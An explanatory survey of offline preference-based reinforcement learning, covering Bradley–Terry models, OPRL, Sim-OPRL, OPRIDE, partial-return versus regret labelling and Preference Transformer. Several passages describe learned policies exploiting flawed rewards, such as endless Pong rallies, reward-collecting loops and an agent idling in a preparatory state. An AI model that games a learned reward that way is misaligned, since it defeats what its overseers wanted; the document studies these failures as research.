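# Learning policies from fixed sets of human preferences: coverage, distribution shift and image observations

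## What it means to learn from recorded comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act over many steps when nobody has written down a numerical measure of success. A person watches pairs of short recordings and says which shows the better behaviour, and an algorithm uses the answers to learn a rule for acting. In the offline form, the recordings exist before training starts, and the algorithm never tries out its own behaviour to produce more.

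Comparisons are attractive because people can often recognise a good attempt at a task even when they can neither write a score for it nor perform it themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a score for this as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple score that roughly fits the task often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. Demonstrations need no score, but a person may be unable to control a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. In one of their experiments, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

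### Sequential decision problems

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. For a robot arm moving a cup, the state might be the joint angles and the cup's position, the actions are motor commands, and the transition rule is the physics of the arm and the cup. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

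A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is a recorded run of a policy. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions from a rollout, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The horizon is the number of steps before the task ends, which may be infinite.

In ordinary reinforcement learning a reward function r(s, a) also assigns a number to each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

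G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) works out in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so reaching the reward sooner is worth more. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

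The value function V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average from that state.

A small corridor that Murphy uses illustrates these quantities. Three cells stand in a column with an exit at each end, and only the bottom exit gives a reward, of 1. The policy always moves down, which is optimal here, and γ = 0.9. From the lowest cell, moving down collects the reward at once, so Q = 1 and V = 1. Moving up first delays the reward by two steps, so Q = 0.9² = 0.81 and the advantage of moving up is −0.19. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, so moving up loses 0.19 of value relative to optimal behaviour.

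All of this assumes that the policy has access to the state. A robot with a camera has only an observation, an image that depends on the state but omits much of it. In Murphy's example of a maze, one picture of a door may match many places, each of which requires a different action. A single image also does not show how fast anything is moving. Two common remedies are frame stacking, which treats the last few images together as if they were the state, and using a policy with a memory of earlier observations. Christiano and colleagues define their segments as sequences of observations and actions, and for Atari games their learned reward depends on the four preceding observations. Many other papers call any input to the policy a "state", even if it is an image.

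### The preference dataset and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference dataset replaces the reward function with pairs of segments or whole trajectories, each pair labeled with the one a person preferred. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) allows a third label for pairs the person finds equally good. Christiano and colleagues allow it too, and discard pairs the person cannot compare.

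The labelled pairs are usually only part of the data. Kang and colleagues assume a larger collection of trajectories, of which people have compared some. The trajectories show how the environment responds to actions, and the labels indicate what the task is. Neither needs to come from an expert. The behaviour policy, which produced the trajectories, may have been mediocre, random or a mixture of several policies.

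To learn from the labels, an algorithm needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden score, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle. For segments, the usual score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Writing R(A) and R(B) for the two sums, the model is

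P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. It equals one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 as A's sum increasingly exceeds the other.

Suppose a candidate reward model, a learned function that scores each state and action, gives these rewards to two three-step segments:

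| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Segment B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose B, which had a predicted probability of 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over the dataset. A label for A increases the difference between the two sums, while a label for B reduces it with a push nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27), because the model gave B a lower probability.

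Segment A would have the same probability of winning if all 1.5 units of reward fell on its first step, so one comparison can't show which step was good. Only other comparisons with overlapping content can show that. Adding 10 to every reward would raise both sums by 30 and leave the probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize their learned rewards to an average of zero before using them.

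They also changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under the plain model, the chance of a "wrong" label shrinks towards zero as the gap between the segments' summed rewards grows, whereas real people keep making mistakes at a steady rate. In the example, this change would lower the probability for A from 0.73 to 0.71. There is a separate dispute about whether summed reward is the right score at all, since people may instead judge a segment by its regret.

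### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Learning algorithms differ in whose behaviour they can learn from and in whether they keep collecting more data. An on-policy algorithm learns from rollouts of the current policy, so it replaces them with new ones after each update. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms for their experiments because their reward model kept changing during training, and these algorithms work better when the reward changes.

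Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, including earlier versions of the policy being trained. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses this ability to learn repeatedly from past experience, which it stores in a replay buffer. A reward model assigns a reward to each stored step, and whenever new comparisons change that model, the system recomputes the rewards for the entire buffer. This makes much fuller use of each human label. However, the policy still acts in the environment throughout training and keeps adding to the buffer.

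In offline learning, the dataset is fixed. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, started with recordings of a simulated robot, a single moving point, travelling between random places in a maze. A person who wanted it to circle the maze anticlockwise compared pairs of segments from those recordings. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers, used it to score the recorded steps, and trained a policy on the result without collecting new rollouts. The policy circled the maze, although no recording contained a complete circuit. This was possible because the data contained all the pieces of one, a condition that researchers call coverage.

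The literature uses "off-policy" loosely. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the term covers any method that can use another policy's data, and that such methods often still collect more during training. Some papers write "fully off-policy" for methods that collect no further data, as Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) do in *Contrastive Preference Learning* for a method trained on a fixed preference dataset. "Offline" is stricter than "off-policy" because it rules out further collection. In principle, any off-policy algorithm can run offline with a pre-filled buffer and no new data, but Levine and colleagues warn that many algorithms that work well with a little fresh experience fail without it.

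Most research on learning from recorded comparisons starts from the fully offline condition, and recent work such as *OPRIDE* (2026) and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) continues to study it. Studies differ in what they fix. Shin and colleagues fix the recordings but let the algorithm choose which pairs a person should label next, so people label the pairs on which its current reward estimates disagree. Hejna and colleagues also fix the labels, so the algorithm has to learn from whatever comparisons it receives.

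### The online loop and the step that a fixed dataset removes

Offline methods descend from an online procedure, and it is easiest to see what they give up by looking at the original. The system of Christiano and colleagues ran the following steps side by side, over and over:

1. Roll out: the current policy acts in the environment, and the system records its trajectories.
2. Ask: a person compares pairs of segments from those trajectories, each one or two seconds long. The system picks pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree.
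3. Fit a reward: the reward models train on all the comparisons so far, with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Improve: a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the adjusted policy supplies the next rollouts.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained policies from human judgements on much harder tasks than earlier work had. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human labels each performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the true score, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task and judged less than 1% of the policy's experience.

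A fixed dataset removes step 1. The other steps can still run, but step 2 can show people only behaviour that has already been recorded. This matters because the loop also corrected the reward model's errors. If the policy found odd behaviour that the reward model overrated, that behaviour appeared in the next rollouts, a person saw it and marked it down, and the reward model improved.

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this correction by gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and performance was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback during learning, not just once in advance. Their test was easier than the offline problem in that the policy could still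 practise in the game, with only the labels fixed. But it was also harder, because the early comparisons showed a policy that had barely begun to learn, whereas a recorded dataset can include competent behaviour. The result is a reason for caution about fixed labels, but it leaves open how well a policy can do with good recordings and an algorithm designed for them.

One family of offline methods first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then plans with it, using only the recorded trajectories. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes this two-phase scheme as the standard approach. The other family, which includes contrastive preference learning, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model.

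## Why learn without new rollouts

Learning without new rollouts removes the chance to correct the policy during training. Researchers accept this because rollouts can be dangerous or expensive, good simulators are often unavailable, people label slowly, and large collections of recordings already exist, though each of these reasons has a weakness.

### The case for recorded data

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of intensive care, where the timing, dose and combination of treatments matter so much that a learner experimenting on patients could cause severe complications or death. Shin and colleagues point out that online preference learning needs rollouts twice, first to produce the behaviour that people compare and again to train the policy. Offline training removes the long period of trial and error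 by a policy that is still bad, but it postpones some of the danger until the policy's first rollout, which is also its first real test. Avoiding that trial and error is a large gain in a hospital and a smaller one in a laboratory where someone can stop the robot.

A simulator would make trial and error safe, but many tasks don't have a good one. It would have to be accurate enough to train the policy and realistic enough for a person to judge the behaviour, and moving a policy from a simulator to the real world is a hard problem. Researchers who develop offline methods still rely on simulators to evaluate them. In *OPRIDE*, running the policies on a simulated tap-closing task showed that the score ranged from 55 to 73 depending on a single setting of the algorithm. Someone who has only recordings must choose such settings without running the policies, which Pace and colleagues call a challenging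 problem for offline learning in general.

Slow labelling is a problem because each answer carries little information. People judge whole clips rather than single steps, so the feedback can be very sparse, as the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes. In an online loop, training waits for these answers or people wait for new behaviour to judge. With recordings, people can label whenever it suits them and several can work at once, though each person labels no faster. The waiting returns when the algorithm uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Shin and colleagues had this problem when they tested their method on people, because their reward models could not retrain quickly enough between questions.

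The last reason is that existing recordings can be reused. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, argue that recordings from many sources can serve a user's preferences even if none were made for that user. However, recordings made for another purpose may contain only what that purpose required. Recordings of good behaviour can also be too uniform. In a small test problem, Pace and colleagues needed the fewest labels when the recorded behaviour was close to optimal, but fully optimal data made learning harder because every trajectory followed the same path and comparisons provided little information.

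### Errors that more labels cannot correct

The main objection to learning without new rollouts is that a fixed dataset cannot reveal or correct the errors of the policy that learns from it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) isolates this problem by comparing pairs of agents. An active agent acts and learns from the results, while a passive agent trains on the same data in the same order but never acts, except for evaluation. In one version, the passive agent starts as an exact copy of the active agent, which then stops learning and only supplies data. The title refers to the passive agent's difficulty in learning from data that don't change in response to its mistakes.

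For preference learning, it helps to separate mistakes about what people want from mistakes about what actions lead to. Labels can correct the former, but they carry no information about the latter. Pace and colleagues prove a bound that makes the division explicit. With high probability, the learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

(a term that shrinks as 1/√N) + (a term that shrinks as 1/√K),

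up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of recorded steps and K is the number of labels. The first term comes from imperfect knowledge of the environment, the second from imperfect knowledge of the preferences. If we can tolerate a total shortfall of ε and the environment term already uses up ε_T of it, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)².

Suppose we can tolerate a loss of 20 points. If ignorance of the environment causes a loss of 10, errors about preferences can cause another 10. If it causes 15, only 5 are left for those errors, and we need four times as many labels. If it causes all 20, no number of labels can guarantee that we stay within the limit. A policy might still do well by luck, because errors about the environment and the reward can cancel out.

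So offline preference learning is most justified when the recordings already show what the relevant actions do and the main thing missing is information about what people want.

### A test with 15 questions

Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), a method from Shin and colleagues, looks for the recorded pairs of segments that are most useful for a person to label. It trains seven reward models on the same labels, each from different random starting values, and uses each model to predict which segment a person would prefer in many randomly drawn pairs. If a fraction p of the models predict the same segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p). A four-to-three split gives 0.24, a six-to-one split gives 0.12, and unanimity gives 0. A person labels the pair with the highest disagreement, then OPRL retrains the models and searches again. Policy training begins after the last pair is labelled.

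This measure ignores how confident the models are. If half of them give segment A a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, an answer would be strong evidence against one group. If the figures are 51% and 49%, the models split just as evenly, but an answer would barely help tell which group is right. The researchers therefore also tried expected information gain, which takes confidence into account. It is about 0.53 bits in the first case and almost zero in the second. In the mazes, the simpler measure still did better.

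In those mazes, a simulated ball had to reach a fixed goal. The dataset held a million recorded steps of the ball travelling to other, random places, and the labels came from the true reward, not from people. In the small maze, a policy trained with 15 questions nearly matched one trained on the true reward. In the medium maze it fell further short, scoring 86 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Randomly chosen questions gave a score of 72. The researchers suspect that comparing short stretches of path is a poor way to convey a destination.

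The advantage of choosing questions is less certain than those two scores suggest. They are averages of three training runs. When the researchers used an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, chosen and random questions both scored 91 on the medium maze. In a traffic-merging task, random questions did best.

### Stitching

The most interesting result is a policy that learned to circle a maze by stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings into behaviour that none of them contains.

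Suppose one recording goes from W through a junction J to X, and another goes from Y through J to Z. The learned reward is 1 for reaching Z and 0 otherwise. Nobody ever travelled from W to Z. At J, however, the data contain two actions, one followed by a return of 0 and the other by a return of 1, so the average is 0.5. OPRL's main experiments use advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but weights each by

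exp((G − V(s)) / β),

where G is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β sets how selective the copying is. With β = 0.25, the action towards Z gets about 55 times the weight of the action towards X, so the policy chooses it 98% of the time. From W, the policy copies the only recorded action, arrives at J, and turns towards Z. This works because the two recordings meet at J. If they passed through different places, the policy would have no evidence about how to get from one to the other.

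The recordings in the circling experiment ran between random points on a five-by-three grid, so they crossed in many places. One of the researchers supplied the labels. With the same kind of data, other preferences produced policies that traced a "2" or a "Z" or stayed near the top. In a separate maze, 25 questions were enough to teach a policy to take a longer route around a forbidden area. These results are good evidence that recorded data can be reused, at least when the recordings cover the whole space and the state consists of a position and a velocity.

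A cart-pole experiment started from worse data. A cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the dataset contained 1,000 trajectories of purely random control, each 200 steps long. Shin and colleagues counted how many of the 200 steps showed the behaviour they wanted, with the cart still in view:

| Behaviour | Random recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced within 24° of upright | 23 | 111 |
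| Pole spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Pole spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The policies clearly learned something that the recordings did not demonstrate, but keeping a pole upright for 111 of 200 steps is not good control. One spinning policy did far better than the other, even though the two tasks are mirror images and appeared equally often in the recordings. The difference probably comes from the particular questions or the training, not from gaps in the data.

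The researchers then recruited six people, all of whom successfully taught the circling behaviour. For the medium maze, each person labelled 100 random pairs in advance because retraining was slow, and the algorithm then used 15 of the labels. Policies averaged 120 with 15 random labels and 117 with 15 chosen by disagreement, compared with 135 for the true reward and no more than 35 for rewards that carried no information. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and again picked 15, both methods averaged about 122.5. Shin and colleagues explain that choosing matters more when there are more pairs to choose from. The study shows that ordinary people's comparisons can replace the true reward in a simple task with a modest loss in performance. Because each participant labelled 100 pairs, it doesn't show that 15 answers from a person are enough when the questions must be well chosen.

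### Asking about simulated behaviour

OPRL can ask only about segments that exist. Pace and colleagues remove this limit with a method they call Sim-OPRL, which learns a model of the environment from the recordings and generates new trajectories inside it:

1. Fit several environment models to the recordings. Each predicts the next state from the current state and action. Where their predictions differ, the recordings give little guidance.
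2. Fit several reward models to the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned environment, with a penalty wherever the environment models disagree.
4. Run these policies in the learned environment and select the two trajectories whose ranking the reward models disagree about most.
5. Ask a person to compare them, then return to step 2.

The penalty in step 3 makes the method pessimistic about dynamics, so it avoids asking people about behaviour whose consequences it cannot predict. The method is optimistic about preferences, because each candidate policy is the best one if its reward model is right. People therefore compare only behaviour that might be optimal. The final policy maximizes the average predicted reward minus penalties for uncertainty about dynamics and preferences.

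Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also tested an online method that collects labels for rollouts in the true environment.

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
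| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | target not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The five-state problem shows why simulation can help so much. One state has a negative reward, and every recorded trajectory passes through it, so comparing recordings gives little information about how bad it is. A simulated trajectory can avoid that state, and a single comparison then shows the difference.

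The sepsis task simulates patients with 1,440 possible states and three treatments that can each be on or off. The online method needed a third as many labels as Sim-OPRL, but it had the advantage that every rollout also improved its knowledge of the environment, as the main objection would lead us to expect. Staying offline required 150 more comparisons, which a hospital might gladly collect to avoid experiments on patients.

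The comparison with OPRL is less decisive for two reasons. The OPRL version in these experiments chose each question from only 45 pairs, although Shin and colleagues expect selection to help most when the pool is large. All labels also came from the true reward, so no clinician had to judge an invented patient. Pace and colleagues suggest that invented histories could be an advantage in medicine, where access to real records is restricted. But a person labelling these histories can judge only the outcomes the model predicts, and if the model is wrong about a treatment's effect, even a correct judgment will be about something that would not happen.

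### Asking about what affects the policy

*OPRIDE* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) also uses recorded segments but changes how the algorithm chooses them. Its premise is that uncertainty about rewards can be irrelevant to finding a good policy. Suppose two actions end the task with an unknown reward between −1 and 1, while two others give a known reward of 0 but lead to states with high returns. An algorithm that looks for uncertain rewards will compare the first pair, even though a good policy would choose neither action.

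OPRIDE therefore looks at values, which include what happens later. It trains two reward models and a value function for each, V₁ and V₂, and then selects the segments A and B with the largest

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

If V₁ gives A and B values of 8 and 4, while V₂ gives them 5 and 7, the result is |3 − (−3)| = 6. The two functions rank the segments in opposite orders, so a single answer will be evidence against one of them. If V₁ instead exceeded V₂ by 3 on both segments, the result would be 0. Their values would still differ, but no comparison between A and B could show which function was right.

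The second change protects the policy from rewards that the model has overestimated. When OPRIDE trains the final policy, it finds the 30% of steps in each batch where its value estimates vary most and lowers the discount factor there from 0.99 to 0.7. At those steps, a next state with an estimated value of 10 contributes 7 instead of 9.9. When rewards are never negative, this always lowers the estimate, so uncertain long-term gains have less influence on the policy.

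With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and OPRL averaged 30. In mazes with a four-legged robot, the averages were 57 and 27. An earlier method that also looks for questions relevant to the policy averaged 57 on the arm tasks and 53 in the mazes, so much of the improvement seems to come from looking for such questions. The choice of question matters a lot in some tasks and very little in others. Keeping the discount rule but selecting pairs by reward disagreement lowered the score for inserting a peg from 79 to 10, but lowered the score for reaching a target only from 88 to 87.

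Ten questions are not always enough. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with ten questions to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, then barely changed with more. The robot-arm datasets also made learning easier, because 50 of the 1,000 trajectories in each came from a noisy version of a program written to do the task, and so showed fairly competent behaviour. In a separate test on five Atari games, 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE beat OPRL on all five, scoring 17.8 against 9.6 in Pong, which suggests that it keeps its advantage when people label inconsistently, provided there are more labels.

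The theory in *OPRIDE* also implies a limit on how much well-chosen questions can help. The bound on the policy's shortfall gains an extra term when questions must come from the recordings instead of from fresh rollouts of candidate policies. This term depends on how well the recordings cover good behaviour and shrinks as the dataset grows, but asking more questions does not reduce it.

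## What a preference label measures

Well-chosen questions help only if the algorithm interprets the answers correctly. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't specify what its two scores represent. The usual choice is partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that people judge something closer to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

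### Partial return and regret

The partial-return model compares the summed rewards R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(R(A) − R(B)).

For regret, let V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) be the value functions of optimal behaviour. The regret of a segment adds up the value lost at each step:

regret(A) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

A segment made up only of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

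regret(A) = V\*(start) − R(A) − V\*(end).

Regret therefore includes partial return, but it also takes into account where the segment began and where it ended.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In two clips, each two steps long, the robot starts five steps from the goal. It moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other, and doesn't reach it in either.

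| | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the clip that moves towards the goal a 98% chance, which is surely closer to what most people would say. The clips' summed rewards also tie if the only reward comes from reaching the goal, because both sums are then zero. In that case the regret model separates the clips only if rewards are discounted.

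The two models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, but its regret is positive because the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. The reward for an ordinary move was −1 and for a move over brick −2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers recruited 143 people online, taught them these rewards as dollar amounts, and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension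 test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 comparisons.

Because everyone had learned the same reward, the researchers could compute both scores for every segment. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the partial return model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagreed, so these figures are stronger evidence about which model fits better than about how well either would predict ordinary comparisons.

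A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the segment that led to a greater improvement in state value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So people consider where a segment leads as well as the rewards it contains.

The researchers also learned rewards from the labels and computed the best policy for each reward. The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often with roughly 20 to 90 labels, and both models always produced it with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected about a fifth of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which had previously produced policies worse than random driving.

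The main practical drawback of the regret model is that V\* and Q\* depend on the reward being learned, so the algorithm must re-estimate optimal behaviour whenever its reward estimate changes. Contrastive preference learning avoids this by using regret to fit the policy directly.

### How the question affects the answer

The closest thing to a replication is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the original one. They tried to make people follow one preference model or the other. In one experiment, they taught people a preference model in the delivery game and then asked them for comparisons in a new spaceship game. Regret fitted the preferences of ten people taught neither model better than partial return fitted those of ten people trained to use it. This suggests that the original result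 was not specific to one map, though the sample was small and the new game was another grid.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" shifted them slightly towards regret, but this change was not statistically significant. Each version had nine participants. Someone working with a fixed preference dataset cannot change the question, but knowing what the labellers were asked may help in choosing a preference model.

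Critics of the regret model mostly object that it requires the labeller to recognise optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses action values but requires the labeller to understand only how the policy being judged would continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead adds the future reward the labeller expects after the segment to the partial return, even if that expectation is mistaken, and proves that an algorithm can still infer the labeller's goals under this model. Both proposals assume that people look beyond the rewards in the segment, but differ from Knox and colleagues' account of how they do so.

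The dispute also affects experiments without human labellers, because scripted labels usually come from partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of labelling short segments this way. Partial return and regret rank two complete trajectories the same way when both start in the same state and actions have deterministic outcomes. However, a label on a long trajectory gives less information about which step was good.

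### What comparisons cannot identify

Under the partial-return model, adding a constant to every reward does not change the predicted preference between two segments of the same length, so no number of such comparisons can reveal the constant.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length or never end, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. It changes behaviour when episodes can end at different times. In the example with a reward of −1 per step, reaching the goal in five steps gives a return of −5, and wandering for 20 steps gives −20. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 5 and 20. The robot should now avoid the goal, even though both reward functions predict the same answers to equal-length comparisons.

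Comparing segments of unequal length provides information about the constant added to every reward. Adding 1 to every reward changes the difference in total reward between a five-step and a three-step segment by 2. But the estimate of the constant is right only if people judge segments by total reward. If they judge average quality and ignore length, the fitted constant will be whatever best matches those judgments, and the policy may end episodes too early or too late.

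Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every episode a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned rewards to an average of zero, which picks a constant but cannot recover the one the labeller had in mind. Researchers can also add steps to the recording after an episode ends, in a final state where the reward is always 0, to give the other rewards a reference point. In their grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically without these extra steps.

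The regret model does not have this ambiguity. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the regrets and therefore the predicted labels. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels for every possible pair of segments are enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

They also show that partial return can fail for a different reason. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning W or losing 10. A person who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether W is 9 or 11, so their labels can't show that the risk is worth taking only if W is 11. Labels based on regret would favour the risky action when W is 11 and the safe action when W is 9. These proofs are a reason to want people to judge by regret, but they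 are not evidence that people do.

### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will learn the advantage function under optimal behaviour instead of a reward, because both models add up one number per step and that function best explains the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the algorithm uses this function as a reward.

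With a perfect estimate of the advantage, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. A policy therefore achieves the highest possible total, 0, by always choosing the best action. The optimal policies stay the same whatever the discount factor. Learning can be faster, because each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences. Further reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since the policy can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state.

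Real estimates have errors, and the missing constant can make the best action's score positive or negative. If a loop through the states has positive total reward, the policy can collect unlimited reward by repeating it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has negative total reward, the policy will end the episode if it can, even in a task where it should continue.

An experiment on 90 small grid tasks with scripted regret labels compared policies that treated the estimated advantage as a reward with policies that chose the action with the highest estimate. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the total estimated advantage around loops correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them. Adding steps after the end of an episode moved the best action's score closer to 0 but did not fully remove the bias. These results may explain why the partial-return model often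 works well despite describing people poorly. They also mean that good average results can hide an arbitrary tendency to finish early or never finish.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a related mistake can be much worse. In its example, an agent spends a long time in a waiting state with a reward of 0, then reaches a preparatory state with a reward of −1. From there, it can either stay or move to a goal with a large reward and then return to waiting.

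Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and the average wait is 98 steps. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. People value the preparatory state because the goal comes next, so suppose the learned reward for that state is 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 1.05 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step. The policy therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

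Marklund and colleagues prove that ordinary reward learning can cause this error. They assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of its last state, while the algorithm assumes that people judge it by the sum of its rewards alone, called the partial return. If each comparison is between single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited labels the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

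The two results are compatible because value and advantage behave differently when the agent stays in one place. An advantage counts the change in value from one state to the next, and these changes cancel when the agent returns to where it started. If the reward instead equals the state's value, the agent receives it at every step it spends there. The harm from using the wrong preference model therefore depends partly on whether the reward model scores actions or only states. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise wherever valuable intermediate states are easy to revisit and the goal is not, but their theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example.

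### Judgements that depend on the rest of the segment

Partial return and regret both score each step from its state and action alone. People watch a clip in order, so an earlier event may change how they see a later one, and a striking moment may count for more than the rest. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore replace the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with

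score(A) = Σ wₜ rₜ.

The reward rₜ depends on the segment up to step t, while the weight wₜ depends on the entire segment. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, this reduces to the partial-return model. In the researchers' network, the weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards. They use the weights only to explain the labels, and train the policy on the rewards rₜ.

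Kim and colleagues trained this model and a standard partial-return model on the same human labels, then trained policies offline with each. The averages below also include policies trained on the true reward:

| Tasks | True reward | Standard model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

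The advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. Much of the difference in hopping and walking comes from one hopping dataset, on which the standard model scored 12 and Preference Transformer 85. Gao, Fang and colleagues reran both methods on that dataset and got 64 and 77 (*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They found that details such as how the rewards are normalized can have a large effect, so the implementation probably accounted for part of the original gap.

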